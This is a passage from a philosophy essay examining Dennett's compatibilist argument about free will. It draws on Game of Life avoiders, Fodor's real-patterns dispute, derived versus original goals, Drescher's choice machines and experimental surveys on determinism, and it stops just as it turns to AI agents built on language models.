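His objection does show that the claim needs more careful wording. In the narrow sense, no particular impact can start out inevitable and later stop being so. If people are going to destroy an asteroid, it was never going to hit the Earth, even in the age of the dinosaurs. But the *kinds* of harm that creatures on Earth can prevent do change over time, so "evitable" works best as a word that relates a kind of harm to a kind of creature.

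Dipu Basumatary similarly argues in *Does Determinism imply Inevitability* that inevitability belongs to the design level of a system, not its physical level. Life can illustrate this. Its rule is only about cells, and no cell can be harmed or defended. At the design level, we can say that a glider arriving at a certain corner destroys a block but leaves a fishhook eater intact, so destruction in that collision is inevitable for a block and avoidable for an eater. This holds wherever on the grid the collision takes place, and it is useful to anyone building things in Life.

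The proposal is incomplete as an answer to Steward, though, because she can ask why we should not also use "inevitable" at the physical level, to mean that each grid has exactly one successor. List's separate kind of possibility for agents doesn't settle this, because it introduces another sense of "inevitable". It would show that some actions are not inevitable-A, where A stands for the level of agents. An incompatibilist could accept this and still say that the same actions are inevitable-N, and that this is the sense she was worried about.

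### The batter who lets the ball hit him

Dennett could have made a better argument from another of his own examples, the batter who could dodge a pitch but takes the hit for a free base. Here the harm actually happens, so nobody can complain that the evitable thing is an event that never took place. The argument would go like this:

1. In some deterministic worlds, a creature is able to avoid a certain harm.
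2. In some of these cases it does not use the ability, and the harm comes about.
3. A harm is inevitable for a creature only if the creature is unable to avoid it.
4. So in some deterministic worlds, some of the things that happen are not inevitable for everyone.

This argument is valid, and it depends on avoiders in a way that the expanded argument did not. A block could not replace the batter, because a block has no ability that it could fail to use. Life could in principle provide an example with a computer pattern that loses a chess game because it failed to castle. The loss would be avoidable if the pattern's program can find that move in similar positions, and inevitable if the program has no instructions for castling.

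An incompatibilist will question the word "able". A sleeping batter still has the skill to dodge but no chance to use it, so skill is not enough for step 3. We can add that the batter is awake, sees the ball in time and would dodge if he chose to, all of which can be true in a deterministic world. The incompatibilist may reply that the batter still could not have *chosen* to dodge if everything, including his wish for the free base, had been exactly the same. She is then asking for a second possible future from the same state, which no deterministic world has.

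The batter argument refutes the claim that, if determinism is true, taking precautions is pointless or an illness we can prevent is no different from one we can't. It does not show that no other sense of "avoidable" matters. Knowles describes compatibilists of this kind as holding that determinism rules out one kind of possibility and free will requires another. Avoiders in the Life world make it easier to see that there are two kinds, but Dennett needs another argument to show that free will requires only the kind these avoiders have.

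## Is the avoidance real, or only a useful way of describing cells?

Steward accepts Dennett's claim that there are avoiders but disputes what follows from it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected to how Dennett reached that claim. Fodor held that beliefs and desires are things in the head, as real as cells and blood vessels. In a 2003 review of *Freedom Evolves* in the London Review of Books, he accused Dennett of "bait and switch", because readers expecting real agents in a deterministic world got things that merely behave like agents.

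### Fodor's objection

Fodor traced the trouble to instrumentalism, the view that a theory is only a tool for making predictions. An instrumentalist about agency counts a creature as an agent if treating it as one reliably predicts what it does. The creature need not have preferences, as long as it behaves as though it did. Evolution can then easily produce agents, since behaving like an agent often helps a creature survive. The causes of the behaviour are not part of the account, so it makes no difference whether they are deterministic.

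Fodor objected to a sentence in which Dennett wrote that evolution, though determined, generates more and more of something that "looks for all the world like avoidance". Everyone in the free will debate already agrees that higher animals *seem* to be agents. People who worry about determinism fear that these animals only seem to be agents, and a theory that cannot distinguish a true account from one that merely fits the appearances does not address that fear.

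Fodor also complained that Dennett's view creates a series running from a rock that "wants to go away" when someone kicks it, to a cat that "wants its dinner", to an author who wants to finish his review. He said that Dennett had no principled place in the series where the quotation marks must come off. He insisted that whether he is an agent depends on what causes his actions and has nothing to do with how well other people predict him. He doubted that Dennett's agents could explain how a mind causes behaviour, since "heuristic fictions don't cause anything".

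Critics often accuse Dennett of changing the subject. Williams and Barwich (2025) reply in *Science as Intuition Pump* that these critics treat past usage as fixing what a word means, whereas Dennett thought philosophers should revise their terms alongside the best current science. That defence is weaker in Life, where the physics is stipulated and no discovery about gliders could show what "avoid" ought to mean.

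Fodor rejected Dennett's test for finding creatures that really avoid things, but he did not dispute that a deterministic world can contain them, which is all that Dennett's first premise claims. He thought determinism was very likely true, and that agents act on their beliefs and desires whether or not it is. He denied only that agents in a deterministic world would be free as Eve was when she bit the apple, so free that even God could not tell what she would do.

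### Bar codes and gliders

Dennett had defended a version of that test twelve years earlier in "Real Patterns", where he described his position as a "mild realism" about beliefs. He began with a much simpler case, a program that printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so that each frame had five black bars. The program then changed some of the dots at random.

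To send a frame exactly, someone can use a "bit map", which has one bit for each dot, or 900 bits. If only a few dots are wrong, she can send a shorter description, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except dots 57 and 88". For Dennett, a pattern exists in some data, and is real, if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He built on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, in which a series is random if nothing much shorter than the series itself can specify it.

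How much noise can a pattern survive? It takes ten bits to name one dot out of 900, so a plain list of exceptions saves space only if fewer than about 90 dots are wrong. Two of Dennett's frames had 25 per cent noise. If that means that about 225 dots were wrong, listing them would take 2,250 bits, which is far worse than the bit map. But better codes exist. When each dot has one chance in four of being wrong, the smallest possible average cost per dot is

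−¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ ≈ 0.81 bits,

or about 730 bits for the whole frame, so the bars are still a real pattern. When each dot has one chance in two of being wrong, the cost rises to a full bit per dot and the saving disappears. Dennett's sixth frame was that bad. The same program had printed it, but he declined to say that it contained a pattern nobody could detect.

A glider starts near the upper left corner of an otherwise empty 200-by-200 grid and heads south-east. Listing every cell from tick 0 to tick 400 takes 401 grids of 40,000 cells, or 16,040,000 bits. A shorter description gives the glider's starting position (16 bits are enough), which of its sixteen forms it has (four shapes in each of four directions, so 4 bits), and the rule that it moves one cell diagonally every four ticks. Spelling out that rule, with drawings of the four shapes, might take a few thousand bits. The whole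 description is still thousands of times shorter than the listing, and it gives the state of every cell at every tick.

Life's own rule also compresses the history, a complication that bar codes do not raise. Given the rule and a list of the five ON cells, at 16 bits each or 80 bits in all, the recipient can work out every later grid. This description is about as short as the one that mentions a glider, and a critic could say that it is the only one that describes what is there.

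Forecasting the glider's position takes far less work under one description than under the other. A person who applies the rule has to check 25 cells at each tick, the nine in the glider's square and the sixteen around it, and look at eight neighbours of each. That makes 200 looks per tick and 80,000 for the 400-tick forecast. A person who knows about gliders divides 400 by four and adds 100 to the row and the column. Forecasting tick 4,000,000 on a larger grid would take 800 million looks by the first method, but still only one division and two additions by the second.

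Dennett put great weight on reducing calculation in this way, but his definition of a real pattern considers only how many bits a description takes. It should also require that the short description be quick to use. Fodor might object that this makes a pattern's reality depend on the observer again, since what counts as quick depends on who is calculating. That is partly right, but the number of steps in a calculation does not depend on anyone's point of view, and the gap between three steps and 800 million would be the same for any creature doing the calculation.

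A forecast based on the glider's regular motion can fail, for example when debris breaks the glider up. Suppose 200 gliders set off across a littered stretch of grid and 180 get through. Someone who bets at even odds that each glider will arrive on schedule will win nine times out of ten. Dennett used betting to separate real patterns from imaginary ones. He remarked that people have made money selling the patterns of astrology, but nobody has got rich betting on them.

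Runestone Academy's *Realism*, a page from a programming textbook, gives the obvious argument that gliders aren't real. A glider is made of cells and doesn't keep the same ones from one moment to the next, so perhaps it is like a constellation, which people see because they are good at seeing shapes. The textbook answers that hurricanes are only patterns of air flow and that people also replace their matter over time. The compression test gives a reason to class gliders with hurricanes rather than constellations, because grouping five cells as a glider makes them easier to predict, while grouping stars as Orion does not.

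Dennett can also apply the test to the rock, the cat and the author. Saying that the kicked rock "wants to go away" adds nothing to a calculation from the force of the kick. Saying that the cat "wants its dinner" predicts that it will turn up in the kitchen, or in the hall if someone moves the bowl there. No physical calculation that anyone could carry out would predict that. The amount of calculation saved is zero for the rock and enormous for the cat, and neither amount is a matter of taste. There may be creatures in between for which the saving is small, so Dennett still cannot say exactly where "wants" becomes literal, but Fodor gave no reason to think that a distinction must have a sharp boundary to be real.

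Some of Dennett's own examples do poorly when the test is applied strictly. The fishhook eater survives a glider that arrives on the right lane, and an observer can predict this from a description of the collision. If the eater were trying to survive, we would expect it to do something about gliders on the wrong lane too, but it does nothing. So the eater's recovery is a real pattern, but a wish to survive is not. Attributing such a wish would start to make sense only for a pattern that detected several kinds of threat and responded suitably to each, because an observer could then predict responses they had never seen by assuming that the pattern will do whatever keeps it intact.

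### What does a pattern cause?

Fodor could accept that gliders are real patterns and still say that they cause nothing. Several readers of a draft of "Real Patterns" thought Dennett held this view of beliefs. He answered in a footnote that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has thereby found a causal power. By this he meant a difference in the world that makes a later difference, which people can test by changing one thing and seeing what happens to another.

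His example was a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. The sign would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York would come to believe that lunch was free. Changing its colour or typeface would matter much less than changing its meaning. So if someone asks why the crowd came, the belief is the right thing to mention.

The same procedure works in Life. Suppose a hacker protects a loaf from a well-spaced stream of gliders by putting a fishhook eater in their path. If she replaces the fishhook with a larger eater of a different shape, correctly placed, the loaf still survives, although most of the ON cells in front of it are different. If she uses a block instead, the first glider and the block destroy each other, and the next glider reaches the loaf. The loaf's survival depends on whether there is an eater in the way, and the exact cells matter only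 because they determine whether there is one.

This shows that Dennett's footnote is too strong in one respect. The patterns in a recording of a Life run have the same short descriptions as those in the run itself and support the same forecasts, but changing an eater in one frame of the recording would not affect the next frame. So a pattern can support predictions without having causal power, and we can only find out whether it has any by interfering with it. Changing an eater in a running grid does affect what happens next, so eaters are not fictions, if a fiction is something that makes no difference.

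The footnote does not remove an older difficulty, which philosophers call the exclusion problem. Since the rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbors, there seems to be nothing left for the eater to contribute. The same problem arises for minds and neurons. Dennett's answer amounts to saying that to cause something is just to be a difference on which it depends. Someone who thinks that causing also involves some kind of pushing or producing will say that only the cells cause anything. She will have trouble finding pushing or producing even among the cells, because cells in Life exert no forces on one another. But our own world does have forces, and Dennett's reply gives her no reason to stop asking about them.

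Fodor was mainly concerned with desires, and here he and Dennett disagree about what is inside the agent. Fodor thought that beliefs and desires are structures in the brain, written in an inner "language of thought", and that everyday psychology works because it dimly detects them. Dennett answered with another set of frames. This time a program scattered black dots thickly around five centres, producing bars with blurred edges. It then repeatedly picked a vertical strip of three dots at random and gave all three the majority colour. Sharp edges gradually appeared, and the result looked much like the bar code, although nothing in the process had specified bars with edges.

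Dennett suggests that a person's behaviour could fit the description "she believes it will rain" in the same way, without any sentence in her head to that effect. Williams and Barwich explain that, on this view, when we attribute beliefs to people we describe the mechanisms in their heads only indirectly, by describing the world those mechanisms are built to cope with.

Dennett imagined two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires differ, but each predicts her behavior well over the years. Then Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she will not. Whichever of them is wrong can dismiss the failure as noise, as both have done with other failures. Dennett concluded that there may be no deeper fact about which account gives her real beliefs. Fodor's complaint that agency should be a fact about the agent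 is strong here, because whether Ella wanted to die seems to be a fact about Ella.

Whether a Life pattern avoids something is easier to settle than what it believes. Suppose a pattern moves aside just before a glider passes through its old position. One observer says it dodged, and another says it was moving on a fixed schedule and the timing was lucky. They can run the grid again without the glider and see whether the pattern still moves. If it doesn't, the glider caused the move. That wouldn't show that the pattern moved out of a desire to avoid the glider, as Fodor wanted, but it would show more than a resemblance to avoidance. So a pattern's avoidance can be a matter of fact even if its beliefs, supposing it had any, were open to rival interpretations.

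### Whose goal does an eater serve?

A desire has to be for something, and so far the only obvious goals in Life belong to the people who build things there. The first glider gun shows how much a pattern's purpose can depend on them. Conway had conjectured that no pattern could grow without limit, and he offered $50 to anyone who proved him wrong. According to Book Excerptise, Bill Gosper's gun did. Hackers now use guns to supply gliders as signals, so the gun's purpose has changed without any change to its cells.

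Suppose a hacker places an eater beside a gun to keep stray gliders from wrecking the gun. The eater could eat gliders even if it had formed by chance, but its job of protecting the gun comes only from her. If it also eats a glider that she needed elsewhere as a signal, she will call that a mistake and move the eater, though it does the same thing to every glider on that lane. The collision counts as a success or a mistake only because of what she wanted.

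Dennett made this point in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) about a "two-bitser", his name for a vending machine that accepts US quarters (two bits is American slang for a quarter). A coin with the right weight, thickness and diameter puts the machine into a state he called Q. A good metal slug does the same, by the same physical process. We may say that Q means "a quarter is here now" and that the machine makes an error when it accepts a slug, but only the intentions of the people who built and use the machine make it a quarter-detector rather than a quarter-or-slug-detector.

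He then imagined someone shipping the machine to Panama. A coin dealer had told him that ordinary vending machines could not distinguish US quarters from the Panamanian quarter-balboas that American mints struck from the same stock between 1966 and 1984. In Panama the machine enters the same physical state as before, but now a quarter-balboa is the right coin and a US quarter is a slug. If the local drinks company chose the machine because it would accept quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts is a success. If the machine arrived by accident, the first acceptance has no meaning until somebody sees a use for it.

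Goals and meanings are *derived* if a thing has them only because its designers or users do. *Original* ones would belong to a thing in its own right. Dennett recalled offering Fodor the vending machine as a simple case to start from, which Fodor dismissed as irrelevant on the ground that artefacts have only derived meaning. They agreed that a vending machine's meaning is derived, but disagreed about whether people are any different.

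Dennett argued that they are not by telling a story about a sleeper. You want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you arrange to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. You cannot trust anyone to look after the capsule for so long, so you put it inside a robot. The robot has to find energy, notice danger and escape it, and since you will be unconscious, it has to make its own plans. It may form alliances with other robots, and one of them may even persuade it to abandon its mission. Anyone who accepts Fodor's view of artefacts must say that, however clever the robot becomes, its goals are derived from yours and it does not really plan or decide.

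Dennett then observed that humans relate to their genes roughly as the robot relates to the sleeper. He borrowed the idea from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who described animals as "survival machines" that natural selection has built for their genes. If the robot's goals are derived because it was built to serve another's interests, then our goals are derived too. People can ignore the interests of their genes and choose their own aims, but the robot could do that too. Dennett concluded that a derived goal can still be real, unless no human goal is real.

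The standard objection is that our goals can't derive from natural selection, because it has no goals. A hacker really wants to protect her gun, but genes want nothing, and selection is only the fact that some things leave more copies than others. Fodor mocked the idea of evolution solving problems by asking which problem the paramecium, a single-celled organism, was supposed to solve. He could see no answer except the survival of the paramecium.

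Dennett granted that natural selection represents nothing, but he argued that it is still sensitive to reasons. Hearts spread because they pump blood, not because they make a sound. We could in principle test this, since an animal with a silent heart that pumped would do well and one with a noisy heart that didn't pump would die. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. It surely doesn't know why, but there is a reason, which existed before anybody stated it. Dennett thought the chain of derivation had to end in a process like this, which has no purposes in mind but produces purposeful things.

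This is a good account of how purposes could begin, but it does not show that ours are derived in the way the vending machine's are. The machine's state means "quarter" because certain people want it to detect quarters, and it would mean something else if they changed their minds. Natural selection has no wishes of this kind. Even if it produced creatures with goals, it is hard to accept that it lends them its own goals, especially since Dennett himself insists that it is blind. *Defending Non-Derived Content (2006)* examines a related paper of Dennett's and finds four claims in it, among them that humans have only derived meaning and that there is no distinction between original and derived meaning. It argues that he establishes none of the four for thoughts. Those two claims also fit badly together, since calling our meaning "only derived" is empty if there is no distinction.

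Dennett's argument about avoidance does not depend on winning this dispute. Suppose patterns have evolved on a Life grid without a hacker, and one of them now detects gliders and moves out of their way. If selection can be a source of derived goals, this pattern's goal of staying intact has the same standing as a human being's. If selection cannot be such a source, any goal the pattern has is its own. Fodor could still deny that it has a goal, but he would have to identify something missing inside it, since he could not argue that it was somebody's tool.

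A hacker could also copy the evolved pattern cell for cell onto another grid, to guard a gun. The copy would respond to every glider with the same internal changes and the same movements as the original. Fodor's review holds that agency depends on what causes an agent's actions, and by that standard the two seem to count equally as avoiders. His view of artefacts suggests that they differ, because the copy has a maker and the original does not. To keep both views, he would have to count a pattern's distant history among the causes of its dodging, even though nothing on the grid when the glider appears shows which pattern evolved.

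## How much agency or free will does avoidance give?

Even if an evolved pattern in Life really does detect gliders and move out of their way, most people would not blame or praise it for its moves, and Dennett did not expect them to. According to *Reason*, he wrote in *Freedom Evolves* that human freedom is real but exists in only one species. If freedom begins with avoidance, he has to explain the steps between a dodging pattern and a person.

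### Choosing as a kind of calculation

Gary Drescher's choice machines, which work out what each of their options would lead to, are one step up from machines that follow a list of rules. Drescher (2006), in *Good and Real*, defended the reality of choice in a deterministic universe. Drescher (2009), in *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, a conference talk, gave a simple example. An agent in a virtual world has tasty fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. The program fixes everything that happens there. The agent works out that it would get the fruit by moving right and fall by moving left. Since it values the fruit and not the fall, it moves right. Drescher holds that choosing simply is this process:

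choose the action *a* for which *V*(what would happen if *a*) is greatest,

where *V* is how much the agent values an outcome.

An agent with the single rule "move right" would make the same move. If someone swaps the fruit and the cliff, the rule sends that agent over the edge, while the choice machine goes left. A designer could add a second rule for the new layout, but a third layout might defeat both rules. A choice machine needs no new rule as long as it can predict the outcome of each move.

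The agent calculates what would happen if it moved left, even though the program guarantees that it won't. Drescher points out that this calculation is why the agent avoids the cliff, and he sums up the point as "inalterability does not imply futility". An agent that skipped the calculation because it took the future to be settled would do worse.

Some people object that the agent doesn't really choose, because the result was settled in advance. Drescher replies that, by the same reasoning, a computer that adds a list of numbers isn't really adding. This is a better comparison than Dennett's thunderstorm, because adding, like choosing, is a procedure that leads to a result. But an incompatibilist can answer that a choice, unlike a sum, must have more than one possible result. Survey experiments suggest that many people without philosophical training agree.

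Drescher also accepted that people can have a choice about some facts of the remote past, which many compatibilists would resist. He defined a property that the universe has at a given moment if the laws of physics lead from its state at that moment to his right hand being up a billion years later. If he raises his hand now, the universe had this property a billion years ago, and if he keeps it down, the universe lacked it. He does not change or cause the past, but he says he has as much choice about the ancient property as about his hand. This contradicts a premise in Gustafsson's version of the consequence argument, that nobody can do anything such that, if she did it, the remote past might have been different.

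Drescher supports this with Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers you a clear box containing $1,000 and a sealed box, and you may take both or only the sealed one. The predictor has already put a million dollars in the sealed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. People who take only the sealed box can expect to leave with a million, though their choice has no effect on what is inside. Drescher thinks they choose rationally. Many others would take both, since that yields $1,000 more whatever the sealed box contains. Because the right choice is disputed, the example cannot show that anyone has a choice about the past.

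None of the protective devices built in Life is a choice machine. Even the semi-Snark, which has a very small memory, doesn't predict anything. A computer pattern could in principle carry out Drescher's procedure, so determinism doesn't explain why the existing devices aren't choice machines.

### Degrees of freedom

In his Amherst lecture, *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) described free will as an especially powerful but vulnerable ability to control oneself. He explained control using the engineering idea of a degree of freedom, one of the separate ways a thing can move or vary. A drone, for example, can move left or right and up or down, and it can also yaw, pitch and roll. Its operator needs a knob or joystick to control each of these. Dennett therefore called each degree of freedom "an opportunity for – or a need for – control".

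A glider in Life has nothing like a joystick, since no part of it sets its direction in response to where it is heading. Drescher's agent controls only whether it goes left or right. In a conversation that Coyne transcribed in *Dan Dennett and Sean Carroll on illusions, consciousness, free will* (2020), Dennett said that people have millions of degrees of freedom, many of them added by human culture. According to the abstract in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018* (2018), people have to settle what to think about as well as what to do. Drescher's agent doesn't have to settle what to think about, because its designer has already decided which options it will compare.

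Language also makes a difference because, as Dennett told Reason magazine, it lets us put our past mistakes into words, remember them and discuss them with others. A person or those around her can then ask why she did something, and if she finds that her reason was poor, she may act differently next time. A choice machine with fixed values can detect errors in its predictions but not in its values.

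Dennett also distinguished causing something from controlling it, contrasting ballistic trajectories with remote control. Someone who throws a stone causes its whole flight but cannot correct it after letting go, whereas a drone's operator can respond to a gust of wind. By this standard, the starting grid in Life causes everything a pattern does but doesn't control the pattern. This is a good answer to people who fear that under determinism the distant past controls us, because the past has no aims and cannot respond to what we do.

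A hacker, however, has aims and can test starting grids in advance. Suppose she runs thousands of them until she finds one in which an avoider, steered throughout by its own detectors, stops exactly where she wants. She never touches the grid during the final run, but it would be odd to say that she had no control over where the avoider stopped. So Dennett's distinction works well for causes without a plan, such as the Big Bang, but less well for a planner who can foresee everything.

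Dennett had this kind of threat in mind when he discussed the writer Sam Harris's remark that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings. Dennett agreed, but added that loving your strings involves protecting them from anyone who would make a puppet of you. People need to keep their thinking private to do this. He thought many had exaggerated this need into a wish to be absolutely unpredictable, which free will does not require.

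### Ann and Beth

The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined a case in which someone fails to protect her values from manipulation. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely long hours because she values her work above almost everything else. Her equally talented colleague Beth has thought carefully about how to live and prefers to leave time for things other than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now has the same priorities as Ann and works the same hours. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous but that Beth is not when she lives by her new values.

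Dennett told Reason that what makes a brain responsible is its organization, particularly its capacity to respond to information and reasons and to reflect. Ann and Beth are equally responsible by that test, because Mele made them psychologically alike in the respects that matter. Dennett's remarks about puppets do distinguish them, since the dean took control of Beth and nobody took control of Ann. But that difference lies in the past, because the dean need not do anything more after the brainwashing, and Beth then runs her own life as competently as Ann does.

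A defender of Dennett can say that the dean wronged Beth and still hold her responsible for what she does with her new values. Beth did not choose them, but nobody chooses the values they grow up with. Dennett said that we are partly responsible for our values, and that children gradually take on this responsibility as their parents let go. Similarly, Beth could become responsible for her values by questioning them and keeping the ones she finds good reasons for.

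This is a reasonable account of what Beth could do later. It is less convincing about the morning after the brainwashing, when she goes to the office for twelve hours because of values that someone else installed the night before. If she cannot yet question those values, then Ann, who is just like her, may not be able to question hers either, but it still seems to matter that Ann came to them in the ordinary way. So if Mele is right, autonomy depends partly on a person's history, while avoidance does not, since an evolved pattern in Life and a hacker's exact copy of it would dodge the same gliders equally well.

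### Is this the freedom people were asking about?

The biologist Jerry Coyne enjoyed *Freedom Evolves* but compared it to a cake that was hollow in the middle. In *Did freedom evolve?*, Coyne (2010) used "free will" to mean that a person could have made more than one choice. Evolution explains why we turn our heads when a baseball approaches, but in his view the movement is "still all physics and molecules", so we don't really choose it. The philosopher Timothy O'Connor, a libertarian about free will, also complained that Dennett's freedom was not the kind in dispute.

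Coyne's step from "all physics" to "not really chosen" is weak, because the same reasoning would show that a calculator doesn't add. It would also put a flinch in the same class as a decision to move house, although only the decision involves comparing outcomes. His objection that Dennett changed the subject is stronger. If "free will" means the power to choose differently with everything else exactly the same, no amount of skill in avoiding things will provide it. Dennett can reply only that this power isn't worth wanting, which an example from Life cannot show.

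Coyne later extended his objection to coercion. He suggested that someone who signs a mortgage because her family wants the house may not be in control, and he described all weighing of reasons as "neural coercion". This makes the word too broad to be useful. A woman who signs because somebody has threatened her children and a woman who signs because she likes the house both have brains that weigh reasons, but only the first has someone else deliberately controlling her decision, which is what "coercion" ordinarily means.

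Coyne also thought that Dennett's case for moral responsibility started from the conclusion that society needs it. As Coyne understood him, Dennett held that we accept responsibility, including punishment, in return for the benefits of belonging to a society. Dennett later compared responsibility to ownership and money in a lecture abstract, which appears in CMU Humanists' *Carl Sagan Fest, featuring Daniel Dennett* (2018). He argued that all three are products of cultural evolution and are still real.

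The comparison with money shows that a status can be real even though people created it. It does not show that anyone deserves to be punished. Acceptance is enough to give a banknote value, but a prisoner can reasonably ask for a justification for being punished, and people's acceptance of the practice is a poor one. Dennett could point out that holding competent people responsible encourages them to behave well, which might justify some punishments. But that would not show that the prisoner could have acted differently in the sense Coyne cares about.

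### Do people confuse determinism with inevitability?

Dennett thought much of the worry about determinism came from a bad habit of linking it with inevitability. If he was right, people who think determinism rules out free will should tend to misunderstand determinism. Philosophers have tested this with surveys.

Most of the surveys build on a 2007 experiment by Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe. Participants read about Universe A, where earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including a man's decision to have French fries, and Universe B, where human decisions are an exception. Björnsson, in *Incompatibilism and “Bypassed” Agency*, reports that over 90 per cent thought our world was more like B. Only 14 per cent said a person in Universe A could be fully morally responsible. Yet when a second group read about a particular man in Universe A who burned down his house to kill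 his family, 72 per cent held him fully responsible. Each group had a little over 40 people.

Nahmias and Murray (2011), in *Experimental Philosophy on Free Will*, suggested that people who gave the incompatibilist answer had mistakenly assumed "bypassing", the idea that people in a deterministic world would act the same way whatever they thought or wanted. On that view, the woman who ducked under the baseball would have ducked even if she had wanted to be hit. Determinism does not imply this, since her wish to avoid the ball can be one of the causes of her ducking.

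They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Two groups read about Universe A, one in a general description and the other in the story of the man who killed his family. The other two read about Universe C, which repeatedly starts from the same conditions and always unfolds in the same way. One of these groups read a general description, and the other read about a woman called Jill who steals a necklace. Everyone then rated seven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three were about free will, responsibility and blame. The other four measured bypassing, and one of these was that a person's wishes have no effect on what they are caused to do.

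The more strongly people agreed with the bypassing statements, the less free will and responsibility they tended to allow. Rose and Nichols report in *The Lesson of Bypassing* that the correlation was −0.73 in one of Murray and Nahmias's studies. The bypassing answers also statistically accounted for the difference between people who had read the two general descriptions. Murray and Nahmias concluded that the mistake largely caused the incompatibilist answers. But one of their four statements was that a person "has no control over what they do", and someone who understood determinism perfectly could agree with that because she was an incompatibilist.

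Rose and Nichols objected that the figures do not show which belief came first. They compared two possible orders:

```
bypassing first:   determinism → "wishes have no effect" → "no free will"
free will first:   determinism → "no free will" → "wishes have no effect"
```

Both orders predict a strong correlation between the two answers. But if bypassing comes first, people who gave the same bypassing answers should, on average, give the same free will answers whether or not they were asked about a deterministic universe. If free will comes first, people who gave the same free will answers should, on average, give the same bypassing answers, again regardless of which universe they were asked about.

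Rose and Nichols recruited 66 people online and kept 60. All of them read about Universes A and B, but some answered questions about A and the others about B. The data fitted the second order well (χ² = 0.90, *p* = 0.34) and the first badly (χ² = 10.31, *p* = 0.001). In this kind of test, a small *p* means a poor fit. Sixty people is a small sample for settling the question, and both answers came from the same questionnaire. Although the second order fits better, an unmeasured belief could explain both answers.

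In their second study, they asked why people who denied free will would also say that wishes have no effect. They suspected that people think decisions are indeterministic by nature, and therefore that nobody in a deterministic universe really decides anything. They recruited 158 people and kept the 95 who passed two comprehension questions. Each read about a deterministic universe with one of three examples, in which John decides to have French fries, John adds 39 and 6 in his head, or an earthquake knocks over a tree.

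| Example | Average agreement that the cause has no effect (1 to 7) | Share who denied that such things happen in that universe |
|---|---|---|
| Making a decision | 4.75 | 47% |
| Adding numbers | 3.50 | 12% |
| A tree falling | 2.00 | 0% |

Nearly half the first group said that nobody in that universe makes decisions, while most of the second group accepted that people there add numbers. Many people therefore reject Drescher's comparison between choosing and adding. This does not show that they are right, but it suggests that their resistance to determinism comes from what they think a decision is, and not only from a careless inference about causes.

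The experiments so far concern bypassing, but Dennett's complaint was that people confuse determinism with fatalism. Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis tested for both in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*. They also tested for a third mistake, which they called intrusion, the assumption that a person in a deterministic world could have decided differently even if everything beforehand had been exactly the same.

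They recruited 377 people online for their first study, which used Universes A and B, and kept 292. For the second, they recruited 325 and kept 272. Its story described a supercomputer that predicts with certainty that a man called Jeremy will rob a bank in 45 years. Everyone in the analysis had passed a simple check on what the story said. Each person rated four statements about one of the three mistakes. In the table, people count as making a mistake if their average rating showed agreement. The table also gives the correlation between those ratings and belief that a person in the story could have free will.

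| Mistake | Made it, study 1 | Made it, study 2 | Correlation with free will, study 1 | Correlation with free will, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing | 91% | 43% | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| Fatalism | 90% | 67% | 0.00 | −0.14 |
| Intrusion | 57% | 71% | 0.81 | 0.61 |

By a stricter count, which treated agreement with even one statement as a mistake, 81 per cent of participants misunderstood determinism. The paper reports 585 participants in total, but the two samples it describes add up to 564. Its list of statements for the second study also seems to swap the headings for fatalism and intrusion. The results make sense only if the error is in the list, since believing that Jeremy could have decided otherwise should go with believing that he had free will.

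These figures support half of Dennett's diagnosis. Most people in both studies agreed, for example, that John would have ended up with French fries "no matter what he tried to do". Some of the other statements are less clear evidence of confusion. An incompatibilist might accept, on the narrow method, the fatalism item that there is "no sense in which events could have unfolded differently".

The other half of the diagnosis, that fatalism is what makes people think determinism threatens free will, has less support. If it were true, people who made the fatalist mistake should have been more likely to deny free will, but the correlation wasn't significant in either study. In the first study this could be because nearly everyone made the mistake, leaving little variation to measure, but in the second a third of the group did not make it. Bypassing did correlate with denying free will in the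 second study. The strongest pattern by far was that people who allowed free will in a deterministic universe tended to think its inhabitants could have decided otherwise. Many answers that looked compatibilist may therefore have come from people who hadn't accepted that the universe was deterministic.

In *An error theory for compatibilist intuitions*, however, Feltz and Millan (2015) found across five studies that people do distinguish determinism from fatalism, although many still attributed free will or responsibility to a person who was fated to act as he did. Those attributions might explain the missing correlation, because someone who thinks that even a fated person can be free has no reason to deny free will when she mistakes determinism for fatalism.

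Researchers still disagree about what the mistakes mean. Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, argued that researchers should stop treating these answers as failures to understand the question. He thinks people have an extreme view of determinism, on which ordinary human agency would be impossible. For example, they say that in a deterministic universe someone could crave ice cream and give in to the craving, but could not resist it. Samuel Murray replied that many participants contradict themselves, agreeing both that a person will act in a certain way "no matter what" and that there was a slight chance he would not. Murray suspects that people who haven't studied philosophy have no concept of determinism at all. Knobe answered that they may have conflicting intuitions, as philosophers do.

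Knobe asked people to imagine computers in a deterministic universe, and they tended to say that a computer's programs and data would still affect what it did. They did not say the same about people's beliefs and values. So they would probably accept that a computer pattern in Life dodges a glider because of its program's calculations. Dennett needs them to see human choice in the same way, but they seem to resist this.

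## Can a deterministic program have goals of its own?

The people Knobe surveyed tended to accept that a computer's program affects what it does, but that is a weaker claim than that a computer can have goals. Whether computers can have goals has become a practical question because companies now sell AI "agents", programs that take an instruction, divide it into steps and carry them out. Many of these agents run on a language model, a program that continues a text one piece at a time. Dennett's argument from Life applies to them directly only if they are deterministic, which depends on some engineering details.

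### How deterministic is a language model?

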